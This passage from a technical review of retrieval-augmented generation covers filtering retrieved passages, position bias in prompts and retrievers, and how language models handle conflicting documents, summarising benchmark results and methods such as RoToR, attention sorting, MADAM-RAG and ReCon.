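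Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work on problems that depend on triples of items, which they say a model can solve only if its depth, width or numerical precision grows with the length of the text. They conclude that small retrievers and rerankers will always let some noise through. Large models should have the capacity to filter, but Liu and colleagues argue that it is hard to teach them this through ordinary fine-tuning without disturbing how they reason.

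The example is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because one layer can link "exhausted" to "Bob" and the next can compare the result with the question. Liu and colleagues don't show that judging a passage's relevance is as hard as the abstract problem in the theory, which concerns triples that could lie anywhere in a long text.

Their experiments don't settle the question either. In most of them, the models read the gold passages together with three irrelevant ones and were scored on their final answers. Liu and colleagues also measured how much attention a model paid to the words of the answer, but only to compare ways of fine-tuning it. A direct test would measure how well models of different depths separate gold passages from distractors as the text gets longer.

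Liu and colleagues did correctly predict from this argument that putting the question before the passages would help. Most language models process text from left to right, so when the question comes last, they process every passage without using it. Putting the question first raised scores in 27 of 30 combinations of model and question set, and the average gain over all 30 was 4.0 points. GPT-4o gained 3.1 points on average, and the largest Llama model gained 8.5. But putting the question first could help even without noisy passages, and they didn't test this. The change is worth testing for anyone building a system, whatever the reason it helps.

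Provence is evidence against the strong form of the impossibility claim, since a small model removed more than half of the text with little loss. However, it processes only one short passage at a time, where the supposed limit would matter least, and the test didn't measure whether it removes hard distractors, the passages that do the most damage. Near-miss passages are probably hard for models to filter for the same reason they are hard to ignore, which would explain the difficulty without a proof of impossibility.

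### Testing a filter

A team can make the two measurements that the break-even formula needs on a few hundred of its own questions with labelled evidence. It should measure the share of needed passages that the filter keeps using the filter's actual output, separately for questions that need one passage and those that need several. For a compressor, this means checking that the compressed text still contains the sentence with the answer and that the sentence still makes sense.

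Reading accuracy before and after filtering should be measured on the same questions, those whose evidence survived the filter. For example, before filtering, a model might correctly answer 80% of all questions with evidence, and after filtering, 88% of those whose evidence survived. If it already answered 86% of the surviving questions correctly before filtering, the filter added only 2 points. The other 6 points of the apparent gain came from dropping harder questions.

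If the filter removes every passage, the system can answer from the model's memory, decline to answer or search again. The team also has to choose among these in advance, so that the model never receives a prompt without passages by accident.

For leading models of late 2026, lower cost is a stronger reason to compress passages than higher accuracy. The strongest models in *VELD-QA* handled whole documents well, so a filter that loses evidence is probably worse for them than no filter. Only a nearly error-free filter could still improve their accuracy by a few points.

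## Ordering passages in the prompt

Reordering the passages takes almost no computation and, unlike filtering, cannot remove evidence. Order matters because many models have a position bias, meaning that their answers depend on where a passage appears in the prompt as well as on its content.

### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known measurement of how a document's position in the prompt affects accuracy. For each of 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, the researchers gave each model 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which held the answer. They moved that document through the prompt and recorded accuracy at each position. In a second task, the models had to find the value for a given key in a long list of key-value pairs.

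Accuracy was usually highest when the answer was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the answer was in the middle. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), no model in the original test used information equally well at every position.

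The shape of the curve depends on the model. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, ran the 20-document test on Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, and Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, ran it on two others. This is how accuracy changed with the position of the document that held the answer:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 62.8% | 53.3% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 63.5% |
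| Qwen1.5-7B | 72.5% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 52.6% | 52.8% | 52.4% | 51.0% |

The two teams scored answers differently, so figures are comparable only within a row. Vicuna's accuracy follows the usual U shape, higher when the relevant document is first or last than when it is in the middle. Qwen1.5 is much more accurate when the relevant document is first, and its accuracy barely recovers when that document is last. Llama-3.1's accuracy changes by less than four points across positions.

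The effect of a passage's position can also change as prompts get longer. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start.

### Why position matters

Researchers usually blame two features of the transformer, the design behind most language models.

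**Causal attention favours early text.** Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If a prompt has 20 passages followed by a question, the 19 later passages, the question and the answer can attend to the first passage, but only the question and the answer can attend to the whole of the last. Information from early passages therefore has more routes to the answer, and each layer adds to this advantage.

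**Position encodings favour nearby text.** Models use these encodings to represent where each token is. The common rotary encoding tends to weaken attention as the distance between two tokens grows, so when the question comes last, it helps the final passages most. The middle passages get neither this advantage nor the one that opening passages have.

Ma and colleagues describe how the two forces combine with content. In the parts of a model that copy from the relevant document, the evidence for document d is:

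evidence(d) = β × c(d) + u(s)

Here c(d) measures how well the document's content matches the question, β is the weight on content, and u(s) is a bonus for the document's position s. In an invented example, β is 1, the bonus is 2 at the ends and 0 in the middle, and the content scores are 5 for the gold passage, 4 for a near-miss and 1 for a random passage. A gold passage in the middle then has a total score of 5, which is higher than a random passage at the end (3) but lower than a near-miss at the end (6). If this account is right, position matters most when distractors closely resemble the evidence, and tests with random distractors will understate its effect.

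*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared transformers with state-space models, which compress the text read so far into a running state instead of using attention. The researchers moved one gold document through ten positions for 800 questions. A small transformer was 5.2 points more accurate with the gold document at the start than in the middle, and 7.5 points more accurate with it at the end. Two state-space models of similar size were no more accurate with it at the start than in the middle, but were 7.7 and 10.5 points more accurate with it at the end.

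This fits the idea that causal attention creates the early advantage, but the models also differ in other ways. In a closer comparison, Behera and colleagues tested an existing state-space model against a hybrid that had some attention layers but was the same size and trained on the same data. The hybrid's early advantage was 1.9 points larger, a difference that could be due to chance.

The prompt's layout can matter as much as the architecture. On 200 questions, a state-space model with no early advantage gained one of 10.3 points when the question was repeated before and after the documents. Another template cut the transformer's early advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5. Ma and colleagues also found that repeating the question before the documents deepened Vicuna's U-shaped curve. Moving the question to the front can raise accuracy, but a team that does this should test the order of the passages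 again.

### Putting the best passages at both ends

Jin and colleagues proposed a simple way to exploit the U-shaped curve. If the retriever ranks the passages d₁, d₂, … dₖ from best to worst, their rule gives each one a position in the prompt:

- if i is odd, dᵢ goes to position (i + 1) / 2
- if i is even, dᵢ goes to position k + 1 − i / 2.

With five passages, d₁, d₃ and d₅ go to positions 1, 2 and 3. Passage d₄ goes to position 6 − 2 = 4, and d₂ to 6 − 1 = 5. The prompt therefore presents the passages in the order d₁, d₃, d₅, d₄, d₂, followed by the question, with the lowest-ranked passage in the middle of the five.

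Jin and colleagues tested the rule with Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B on Natural Questions and PopQA, using both e5 and BM25 as retrievers. It made almost no difference with few passages but consistently beat the original ranking with many (Gemma-2-9B has room for about 40). They compared it only with the original ranking, so a shuffled or reversed order might have helped as well.

A favoured position strengthens misleading passages as well as good ones, contrary to the rule's assumption. In a 2025 study, Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B one hard distractor and four weak ones, with no passage that held the answer. The distracting effect of the whole set was 36–44% when the hard distractor came first or last, and 28–34% when it was in between.

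They then took the top five passages from a real search with reranking and compared five orders. Two of these used the position preferences they had measured for each model. "Favour evidence" puts the top-ranked passages where the model makes best use of a relevant passage. For Qwen this gives d₂, d₅, d₄, d₃, d₁, which is nearly the reverse of Jin and colleagues' order. "Limit distraction" puts the top-ranked passages where a distractor does least harm.

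| Generator | Ranked | Reversed | Shuffled | Favour evidence | Limit distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

No order performed significantly better or worse than shuffling. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that the retriever ranks both relevant passages and hard distractors near the top, so any rule based on rank moves both into the favoured positions. Whether the rule helps or harms depends on whether the top passage is evidence or a distractor.

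In their controlled tests, Qwen answered 76.7% of questions correctly with the relevant passage last and a hard distractor third, and 71.6% with the two swapped. The difference shows how much a better-informed ordering rule could gain. But a system would have to identify the hard distractor to choose the better order, and it would then do better to remove it. Accuracy was 79.0% to 82.7% when all the distractors were weak.

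In the table, the reversed order, which puts the best passage next to the question, scored at least as high as the ranked order for every generator. With Qwen, it scored 0.1 to 2.8 points higher for all four search methods. This small pattern is worth testing, but the comparisons share the same questions, so they are not independent evidence.

Cuconasu and colleagues studied only k = 5 and k = 10, so their results don't contradict the gains that Jin and colleagues found with many more passages. A long prompt has more text in the middle, where the model can overlook it, in addition to any harm from length alone.

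Randl and colleagues also found little position bias when they measured how much each passage influenced the answer. Early passages had more influence when the list was in ranked order, and the prompt told the models that it was ranked. When they shuffled the list, influence spread evenly across positions, so the models seem to have responded mainly to content.

### How much bias remains in current models

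Li and colleagues published the most direct check of newer models in October 2026. They gave each model 20 documents and placed the one with the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th position, using the same 500 questions per language each time. The table shows the gap between the best and worst position, in percentage points, with reasoning switched off:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
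|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but a shallow one. Some of the remaining gap between the best and worst of the five positions is probably due to chance, because scores vary randomly even when position has no effect. If a tenth of the questions were toss-ups at every position, this variation alone would produce an expected gap of about 1.6 points. GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap in English is therefore weak evidence of position bias, while Qwen3-1.7B's 6.8-point gap probably reflects a real effect.

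Reasoning flattened the curves of both DeepSeek models further. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these questions and missed the most relevant document in 28%. Reasoning takes more time and computation, but it seems to help the model compare passages instead of settling on one that happens to be well placed.

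Li and colleagues made the test easier by drawing the other 19 documents at random, since few of those would have looked like an answer. The gaps are also differences between average scores, which can stay the same when some answers become correct and others become incorrect. The order-robustness measure described earlier would detect these changes.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with harder distractors. In *Lost at the End*, they tested open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about a photograph using ten Wikipedia passages. Nine of the passages were distractors that a strong retriever had ranked in its top 50. On two question sets, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the gold passage first than with it last. The gap was still 10.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

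When Liu and colleagues removed the photograph and changed nothing else, the gap was at least as large in all three cases they tried, so the photograph was not the cause. The models relied on whatever came first. When asked who operates Dresden's main railway station, with the gold passage last, one model named the operator of the Munich underground, taken from a distractor about Munich.

The researchers reversed the order of the distractors to separate the effect of position from that of similarity. The model then took 73 wrong answers from the first passage, which was the least similar distractor, and only 7 from the most similar one. A second gold passage helped little if it came late. On 240 questions, accuracy was 50.8% with one gold passage in first place, but 41.7% with two in fifth and tenth place.

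Even so, reordering did not clearly help. On questions where the retriever had already put the gold passage in its top ten, moving it to first place raised accuracy from 47.6% to 50.8%, a gain that could be due to chance. Moving it to last place significantly lowered accuracy, to 42.1%. Qwen-2.5-7B, the text model that Cuconasu and colleagues tested, did best with the relevant passage last, so an order that works well for one model can lower another's accuracy.

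Position bias therefore seems small in leading models, at least with easy distractors, but still substantial in some small and multimodal models. None of these tests combined a leading 2026 model with hard distractors, which is the case that matters most for a system built on such a model. Passage order can also affect which side a model's answer supports when passages disagree.

### Changing how the model reads

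The best order may depend on the model and on which passages are misleading, so another approach is to make the model less sensitive to order. The methods below need access to the model's weights or internal attention, so they suit open models.

The simplest form of order-invariant attention processes each passage separately and gives them all the same position numbers, so their order has no effect. But the model then can't use one passage while processing another. In Yoon and colleagues' test with 20 documents, two such methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from more than 50% to 26.3% with one and about 4% with the other.

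A later method, PINE, lets each passage attend to all the others by treating it as though it came last. It orders the others by similarity, which it recalculates for every token, layer and attention head. This recalculation is slow. With 30 documents, 42% had the same similarity score as another, so the original order could still affect the result.

Yoon and colleagues' own method, RoToR, puts the passages in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and rotates them so that each takes a turn as the last item. With passages A, B and C, the model processes C as the last item in A, B, C, then A as the last in B, C, A, and B as the last in C, A, B. The retriever's order therefore no longer matters. With 30 documents, RoToR took 43% less time than PINE.

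With RoToR, Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.6% to 61.4% at every position tested for the answer among 20 documents, compared with 51.0% to 54.8% for the unmodified model. For Qwen1.5-7B, average accuracy over the five positions rose by 2.5 points, but accuracy with the answer in first place fell from 72.5% to 62.6%. A good retriever often puts the evidence first, so such a model could do worse in practice after losing its bias toward the first document.

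**Attention sorting.** This method keeps the model unchanged but uses its attention to reorder the documents. The model starts to answer, and the system adds up the attention that the first generated token gives to each document. It then places the documents that received most attention last, closest to the question, and repeats the process. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested it with prompts of about 28,000 tokens:

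| Model | No sorting | Sorted once | Sorted once, corrected for position | Sorted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 35.8% | 47.2% | 55.8% | 70.7% |

The corrected version subtracts or divides out the attention a document would get from its position alone. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and tuned the correction on the same questions used for the results, so the corrected scores may be too high. Both models are old, and the test used synthetic articles with one correct document among many unrelated ones. A hard distractor might attract as much attention as the evidence, and sorting would then move it next to the question.

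**Training on shuffled passages.** An early remedy, *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), trained Mistral-7B on questions whose answers could lie anywhere in a long text. Ma and colleagues explain why the arrangement of training passages matters. A model trained to predict the answer learns how likely each position is to hold it:

weight of position j ∝ π(j) × F₁(xⱼ) / F₀ⱼ(xⱼ)

Here π(j) is how often the answer stands at position j in the training data. F₁ is the probability of seeing the document xⱼ if it holds the answer, and F₀ⱼ is the probability of seeing it at position j if it is a distractor. Retrievers put the most answer-like distractors first. Suppose a plausible answer appears in 60% of gold documents, 30% of first-place distractors and 5% of last-place distractors. For a document with a plausible answer, the ratio F₁/F₀ⱼ is then 2 in first place and 12 in last place,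 so the model learns to discount early passages. If the answer's position is random and the distractors are shuffled, position carries no information.

Their method, exchangeable self-distillation, applies this in three steps:

1. Put the answer document in a random position among 20 and shuffle the 19 distractors.
2. Record the answer that the model gives when it reads the answer document alone.
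3. Train a small set of added weights to give the same answer with all 20 documents in the prompt.

Training Vicuna-7B took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics processor. Its average accuracy over the five answer positions rose from 56.6% to 65.3%, and its accuracy at the worst position rose from 51.3% to 58.4%. Both measures rose for all six models tested, although Vicuna lost 4.4 points when the answer came first. Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.0 to 5.5 points when the documents were in the order a real retriever returned them.

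Shuffling appears to account for much of the benefit. When Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna on reference answers with the passages in retrieval order, accuracy fell to 53.3% when the answer was in the first passage. With shuffled passages, it was 62.2%, and average accuracy was close to that of self-distillation. Teams that fine-tune a model on their own search results should therefore shuffle the passages before training.

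### Position inside a passage

Embedding retrievers have a position bias too. As described earlier, they rank passages higher when the key sentence comes first, so they can miss evidence further down a passage and never pass it to the generator.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models as retrievers, each on four sets of about 41,000 examples. Three sets had the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of the documents, one each, and the fourth spread it evenly over all three positions. Every model came to favour the position its training data emphasised, despite large differences in architecture. This helps explain why retrievers usually favour the openings of documents, because relevant text appears early in MS MARCO, a common training set.

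Yu and colleagues measured sensitivity as one minus the ratio of the worst score to the best across positions. Balanced training lowered it by 56% to 87%, while average retrieval quality remained competitive. For BERT-base, sensitivity was 0.28 after training on beginnings and 0.14 after balanced training.

Few teams train their own retriever, but Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which BM25 and cross-encoder rerankers were robust to this bias. Combining BM25 with embedding search can therefore recover some passages whose evidence comes late. In shorter passages, the evidence also can't be as far from the start.

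### Choosing an order

A team can measure its generator's position bias by placing a gold passage first, in the middle and last among hard distractors from its own collection. If accuracy hardly changes, any fixed order is fine. If it does change, the team should compare the ranked, reversed and both-ends orders on real search results, using the k and prompt planned for release. This test is most worthwhile for small models and prompts with dozens of passages. With five or ten passages, Cuconasu and colleagues recommend working on retrieval quality and the model's resistance to distractors instead.

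## Answering when retrieved documents contradict each other

Passage order can determine which answer the model gives when two passages support different answers and both look credible. A distractor that contains a wrong answer can cause such a conflict. Passages also disagree because one is out of date, they describe different people with the same name, or experts hold different views. Each case calls for a different response.

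### How often search results disagree

Retrieved documents can contradict each other even when the question is unambiguous. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) took about 1,500 questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. Crowd workers considered each result separately, and a question counted as conflicting if different results led to different answers. About 25% of the questions were conflicting, and 10% had at least three different answers.

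This definition is looser than contradiction, and the workers saw only Google's short snippets, which can mislead. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these referred to different events in the company's history. The 25% figure is therefore probably too high for true contradictions. It better estimates how often a model that reads only snippets has to choose between answers.

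Misinformation seems to cause few of the conflicts between retrieved documents. Cattan and colleagues collected Google results for 458 questions from datasets known to produce conflicts. Expert annotators traced 115 cases to differing opinions or research findings, 62 to outdated information and only five to misinformation. Because of how the questions were chosen, these shares don't describe ordinary searches. The researchers suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines demote unreliable pages. A system that searches a company's own documents may not do this.

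### Six types of conflict

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts conflicts into six types. The same-sex marriage example in the table comes from Cattan and colleagues, and the others from Yang and colleagues.

| Type | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation: at least one passage is false | One passage reports that metformin helps to reverse lung fibrosis in mice. Two invented passages deny it. | Choose the correct answer |
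| Inferential: the conflict appears only after some reasoning | Two lines of reasoning about the same patient end in different diagnoses, and one contains a mistaken step. | Choose the conclusion that follows from the evidence, or say that none does |
| Temporal: each passage was true at its own time | Pages from different dates say that 35, 37 or 38 countries have legalised same-sex marriage. | Give the current figure, or the one for the date in the question |
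| Granularity: the answers differ in detail but are compatible | One diagnosis names a syndrome, and another names the specific pathogen. | Give both and explain how they fit together |
| Perspective: the passages take incompatible positions | One passage on longer school days reports better mathematics results, and another warns about lost sleep. | State both sides |
| Ambiguity: the passages concern different things with the same name | For "What is Peter Cusack known for?", one passage describes a musician and another a rugby league player. | Cover both people, or ask which one the user means |

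A conflict is temporal rather than misinformation if every passage was true at some time, so a system needs dates to tell the two apart. For conflicts of opinion, Cattan and colleagues ask whether one person could reasonably agree with all the passages. If so, the response should combine the answers without presenting them as a debate.

For ambiguous questions, both teams expect a response that covers every meaning. Cattan and colleagues mention asking a clarifying question instead, but they want one approach for every type of conflict. In a chat system, asking makes more sense when a name has many possible meanings or a wrong guess would cause serious problems. If there are only two meanings, answering for both saves the user a turn.

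### What models do with conflicting passages

WikiContradict (2024), an early benchmark, used contradictions tagged on Wikipedia. Cattan and colleagues say its annotators wrote questions about pairs of contradictory paragraphs. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues report that leading models of the time often ignored the conflict and answered too confidently.

Models also answer less accurately when ordinary search results conflict. In the test by Liu, Ning and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the reference answer to 42.5% of questions with conflicting results and 54.1% of the others. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 35.8% and 53.1%. Part of the gap may arise because the questions with conflicting results were harder. Questions beginning with "how" produced conflicts almost 40% of the time, compared with about 20% for those beginning with "who".

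A response can contain the right answer and still handle the conflict badly. On CONFLICTS, Cattan and colleagues' benchmark of 458 questions, models from 2024 and 2025 included the correct answer 87% to 92% of the time when there was one, but only 59% to 68% of all responses treated the conflict appropriately. When asked when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, one model tried to reconcile a true statement with a false one. It gave the correct premiere date, then added that the season "was released" on the date of its final episode.

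Differences of opinion were the hardest type of conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, handled only 36.2% of them appropriately, compared with 78.4% of cases without a conflict. Models typically presented only one side or strongly favoured one. A language model graded these responses and agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 examples.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a benchmark of 500 questions that combines ambiguity, false documents and noise. Each question has one to three correct answers, such as the birth years of different people with the same name. On average, the prompt contains 3.8 documents that support a correct answer, 0.6 false ones and 1.1 irrelevant or low-quality ones. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no false one. With all the documents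 in one prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 32.6%, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.6%.

**Conflicts between text and knowledge graphs.** Some systems retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, which stores them as triples such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConflictQA, a benchmark in which either the triples or the text are made false. On 802 simple questions, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right set of answers 87.3% of the time when the sources agreed, 51.9% when the text was false and 32.1% when the triples were false. False triples cut this score by more than half for all 12 models tested.

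These losses overstate the models' failure. For the simple questions, either source alone gave an answer, and nothing in the prompt established which one was right. A model could choose correctly only by drawing on its training or judging which source looked more plausible. Listing both answers did not count as an exact match, although it might be the best response in a working system. In one example, GPT-4o gave both New York City and Los Angeles as Nixon's place of death. When told to reason step by step, it chose Los Angeles because the false text was more detailed than the triple.

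ConflictScore measures the share of claims in a long response on which the source documents disagree. A language model splits the response into claims and checks each one against every document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. If four of six claims are in conflict, the score is 0.67. A lower score is better. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as support, so a claim that mentions an exception can gain support from documents on both sides.

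Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had three models write short reports from conflicting web pages on 100 controversial topics. About half of the claims were in conflict, and asking for balance barely helped. Asking GPT-5.4-Mini to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered its share of conflicting claims from 51.3% to 50.4%, and giving it detailed rules lowered the share to 50.2%. The detailed rules raised Qwen3-32B's share from 53.9% to 55.8%. However, the metric can penalise balanced writing, because it may count both statements as conflicts when a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B.

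### A preference for earlier passages

Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 5,781 examples covering their six types of conflict. GPT-5 chose the correct answer in 68.0% of temporal conflicts and 61.5% of misinformation conflicts. No model exceeded 44.3% on inferential conflicts.

For the other three types, where the response should draw on every passage, they estimated how much each passage contributed. They gave a small language model different combinations of the passages and measured how much each passage raised the probability of the response. This is the first passage's share of the total contribution to responses from Llama-3.1-8B:

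| Type | Share if all passages contributed equally (approximate) | First passage, original order | First passage, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% |
| Granularity | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% |
| Perspective | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% |

Earlier passages also contributed more in the six other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shuffling the passages can keep the same source from benefiting every time, but each user still gets a response that leans towards the passages that came first. The contribution scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a kappa of 0.50 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two human raters agreed with each other no better.

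This bias is consistent with the small position effects that newer models showed when one gold passage was mixed with random ones, because position matters most when passages match the question about equally well. The favoured position may again differ between models. In one ConflictQA condition with false triples, putting the correct evidence first raised Qwen3-8B's F1 by 19.7 points but lowered GPT-5.1's by 4.8. Teams that test passage order should therefore include pairs of conflicting passages.

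### Identifying the conflict before answering

The simplest remedy that Cattan and colleagues tested uses two requests to the model. They first gave the model the question, the search results and definitions of the conflict types, and asked which type applied. They then asked for an answer in a second request that included the type the model had named.

Asking the model to name the type of conflict and then answer in a second request raised the share of appropriate responses by 9.0 points on average, compared with 6.8 points when one request covered both steps. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the two-step method raised the score on differences of opinion from 36.2% to 73.3%, but lowered it from 78.4% to 74.7% where there was no conflict. The method requires processing all the passages twice, and its benefit depends on naming the type correctly, which models did only 53% to 65% of the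 time. When the researchers supplied the correct type, the average gain was 24 points, so better classification could improve responses considerably.

Zhao and colleagues separate the steps differently. In their method, XoT, the model first lists every candidate answer with a short explanation, without judging any of them. In a second request, it compares the explanations and chooses an answer. On the simple questions, XoT raised GPT-4o's exact matches from 32.7% to 43.1% when the triples were false, but lowered them from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was false. If both kinds of error were equally common, GPT-4o would gain about 3 points, while o3-mini would lose about 6.

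Pointing out conflicts can also prompt a model to revise its answer. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had four models answer two-option questions from ten search results, checked the answers with ConflictScore, and asked the models to answer again with the conflicts pointed out. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points over ordinary RAG, but by only 0.8 to 2.2 points over a prompt that encouraged attention to the evidence. When ConflictScore detected a conflict, the models corrected 37% to 74% of their wrong answers on the second attempt and changed fewer than 4% of their right answers to wrong ones.

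The number of checks grows with the length of the answer, because the system compares every claim with every document. For six claims and ten documents, it runs 60 checks before the model starts revising the answer.

### One agent per document

MADAM-RAG, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps the documents apart so that a well-covered answer does not crowd out a less common one:

1. The system gives each document to a separate agent, which is another copy of the same language model. Each agent answers the question from its own document.
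2. An aggregator, again the same model, reads the agents' answers and explanations and writes a summary. It can keep several answers if they concern different people, and reject those that seem false.
3. Each agent reads the summary and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

The table compares this method with putting all the documents in one prompt. Each FaithEval question has one correct answer and comes with some false evidence. AmbigDocs questions involve names that several people or things share.

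| Model | FaithEval: one prompt / MADAM-RAG | AmbigDocs: one prompt / MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs: one prompt / MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3% / 43.1% | 54.2% / 58.2% | 32.6% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% / 57.7% | 41.2% / 52.7% | 20.6% / 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% / 38.5% | 51.5% / 63.0% | 25.0% / 28.0% |

The gains are large when a test contains one kind of conflict, but only 1.8 to 5.8 points on RAMDocs, which mixes different kinds. Real search results are probably closer to the mixed case.

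The debate also takes many more requests. With six documents, each round needs six agents and an aggregator, so three rounds take 21 requests instead of one. The prompts are shorter, but the system processes every document again in each round. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rounds after the first accounted for 5.3 of the 15.8 points gained on FaithEval, so a single round may be a better compromise.

### Changing the model itself

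Yang and colleagues use activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes. It works in three steps:

1. For a fifth of the examples, run the model on each passage separately and average the internal states at each layer. Call this average μ. Then run it on all the passages together and record the state c.
2. Average μ and c over those examples and calculate the direction from one to the other: u = (μ − c) / ‖μ − c‖.
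3. When answering new questions, add u to the state at every generated token, which pushes the model towards using the passages more evenly.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts, from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential ones and from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation. Its responses to the other three types of conflict drew on the passages more evenly. The larger GPT-OSS-20B gained 10.0 points on inferential conflicts but only 0.9 on temporal ones.

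Correcting position bias may explain only part of this. Another steering method, which makes a model rely more on its context as a whole, raised Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts by 15.2 points, while the new method raised it by 19.2. Using passages more evenly also seems ill-suited to misinformation, where the model should ignore the false passage. Steering needs no labelled answers or retraining, but it works only with open models and slows generation. In the three conflict types with one correct answer, it also slightly lowered the share of claims that the passages supported.

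**Training on mixed conflicts.** Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, train a model on conflicts between passages together with conflicts between the passages and its own memory. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes five answers to each question and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The strength of the learning signal from each answer is its advantage:

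advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) / (their standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If all five answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. One type of conflict can therefore dominate training while the model makes little progress on the other. ReCon compares the average size of the advantages for the two types. When one type's average falls too far below the other's, ReCon picks recent questions of that type on which every attempt failed. For each question, it chooses a failed attempt in which the model was uncertain and close to the right answer, returns to a point where uncertainty rose sharply, and generates new continuations from there.

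The table shows F1 scores for conflicts between passages only. The models were trained on part of ConflictBank, so RAMDocs tests whether they can also handle conflicts in a dataset they were not trained on. KCR is an earlier method designed for this type of conflict.

| Model | ConflictBank: ordinary training / KCR / ReCon | RAMDocs: ordinary training / KCR / ReCon |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 / 73.1 / 75.1 | 50.9 / 52.7 / 54.7 |
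| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4 / 82.2 / 82.0 | 57.2 / 59.4 / 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 / 78.0 / 79.7 | 53.8 / 57.3 / 58.6 |

ReCon beats ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.0 to 6.4 points, but it beats KCR by at most 2.1 points. Its main benefit is that it also handles conflicts with the model's memory, where KCR is weaker. ReCon needs a conflict label for every training question and extra computation to generate the new continuations. Training on one type of conflict and then the other did not work as well, because the models lost some of what they had learned first.

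### Why counting documents can fail

Following the majority was the most common reason that crowd workers in the study by Liu, Ning and colleagues gave for choosing between conflicting answers. But at least half of the search results supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases. Telling models to take a majority vote changed the number of exact matches by only four or five out of about 200 conflicting questions, and the number fell for GPT-4o-mini.

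A majority of retrieved documents can also be wrong because they are not independent. Suppose a system retrieves five pages about when a bridge opened. Three give 1931, all based on the same mistaken report. The other two give 1932, based on separate records.

| Way of counting | 1931 (wrong) | 1932 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| By page | 3 | 2 |
| By origin | 1 | 2 |

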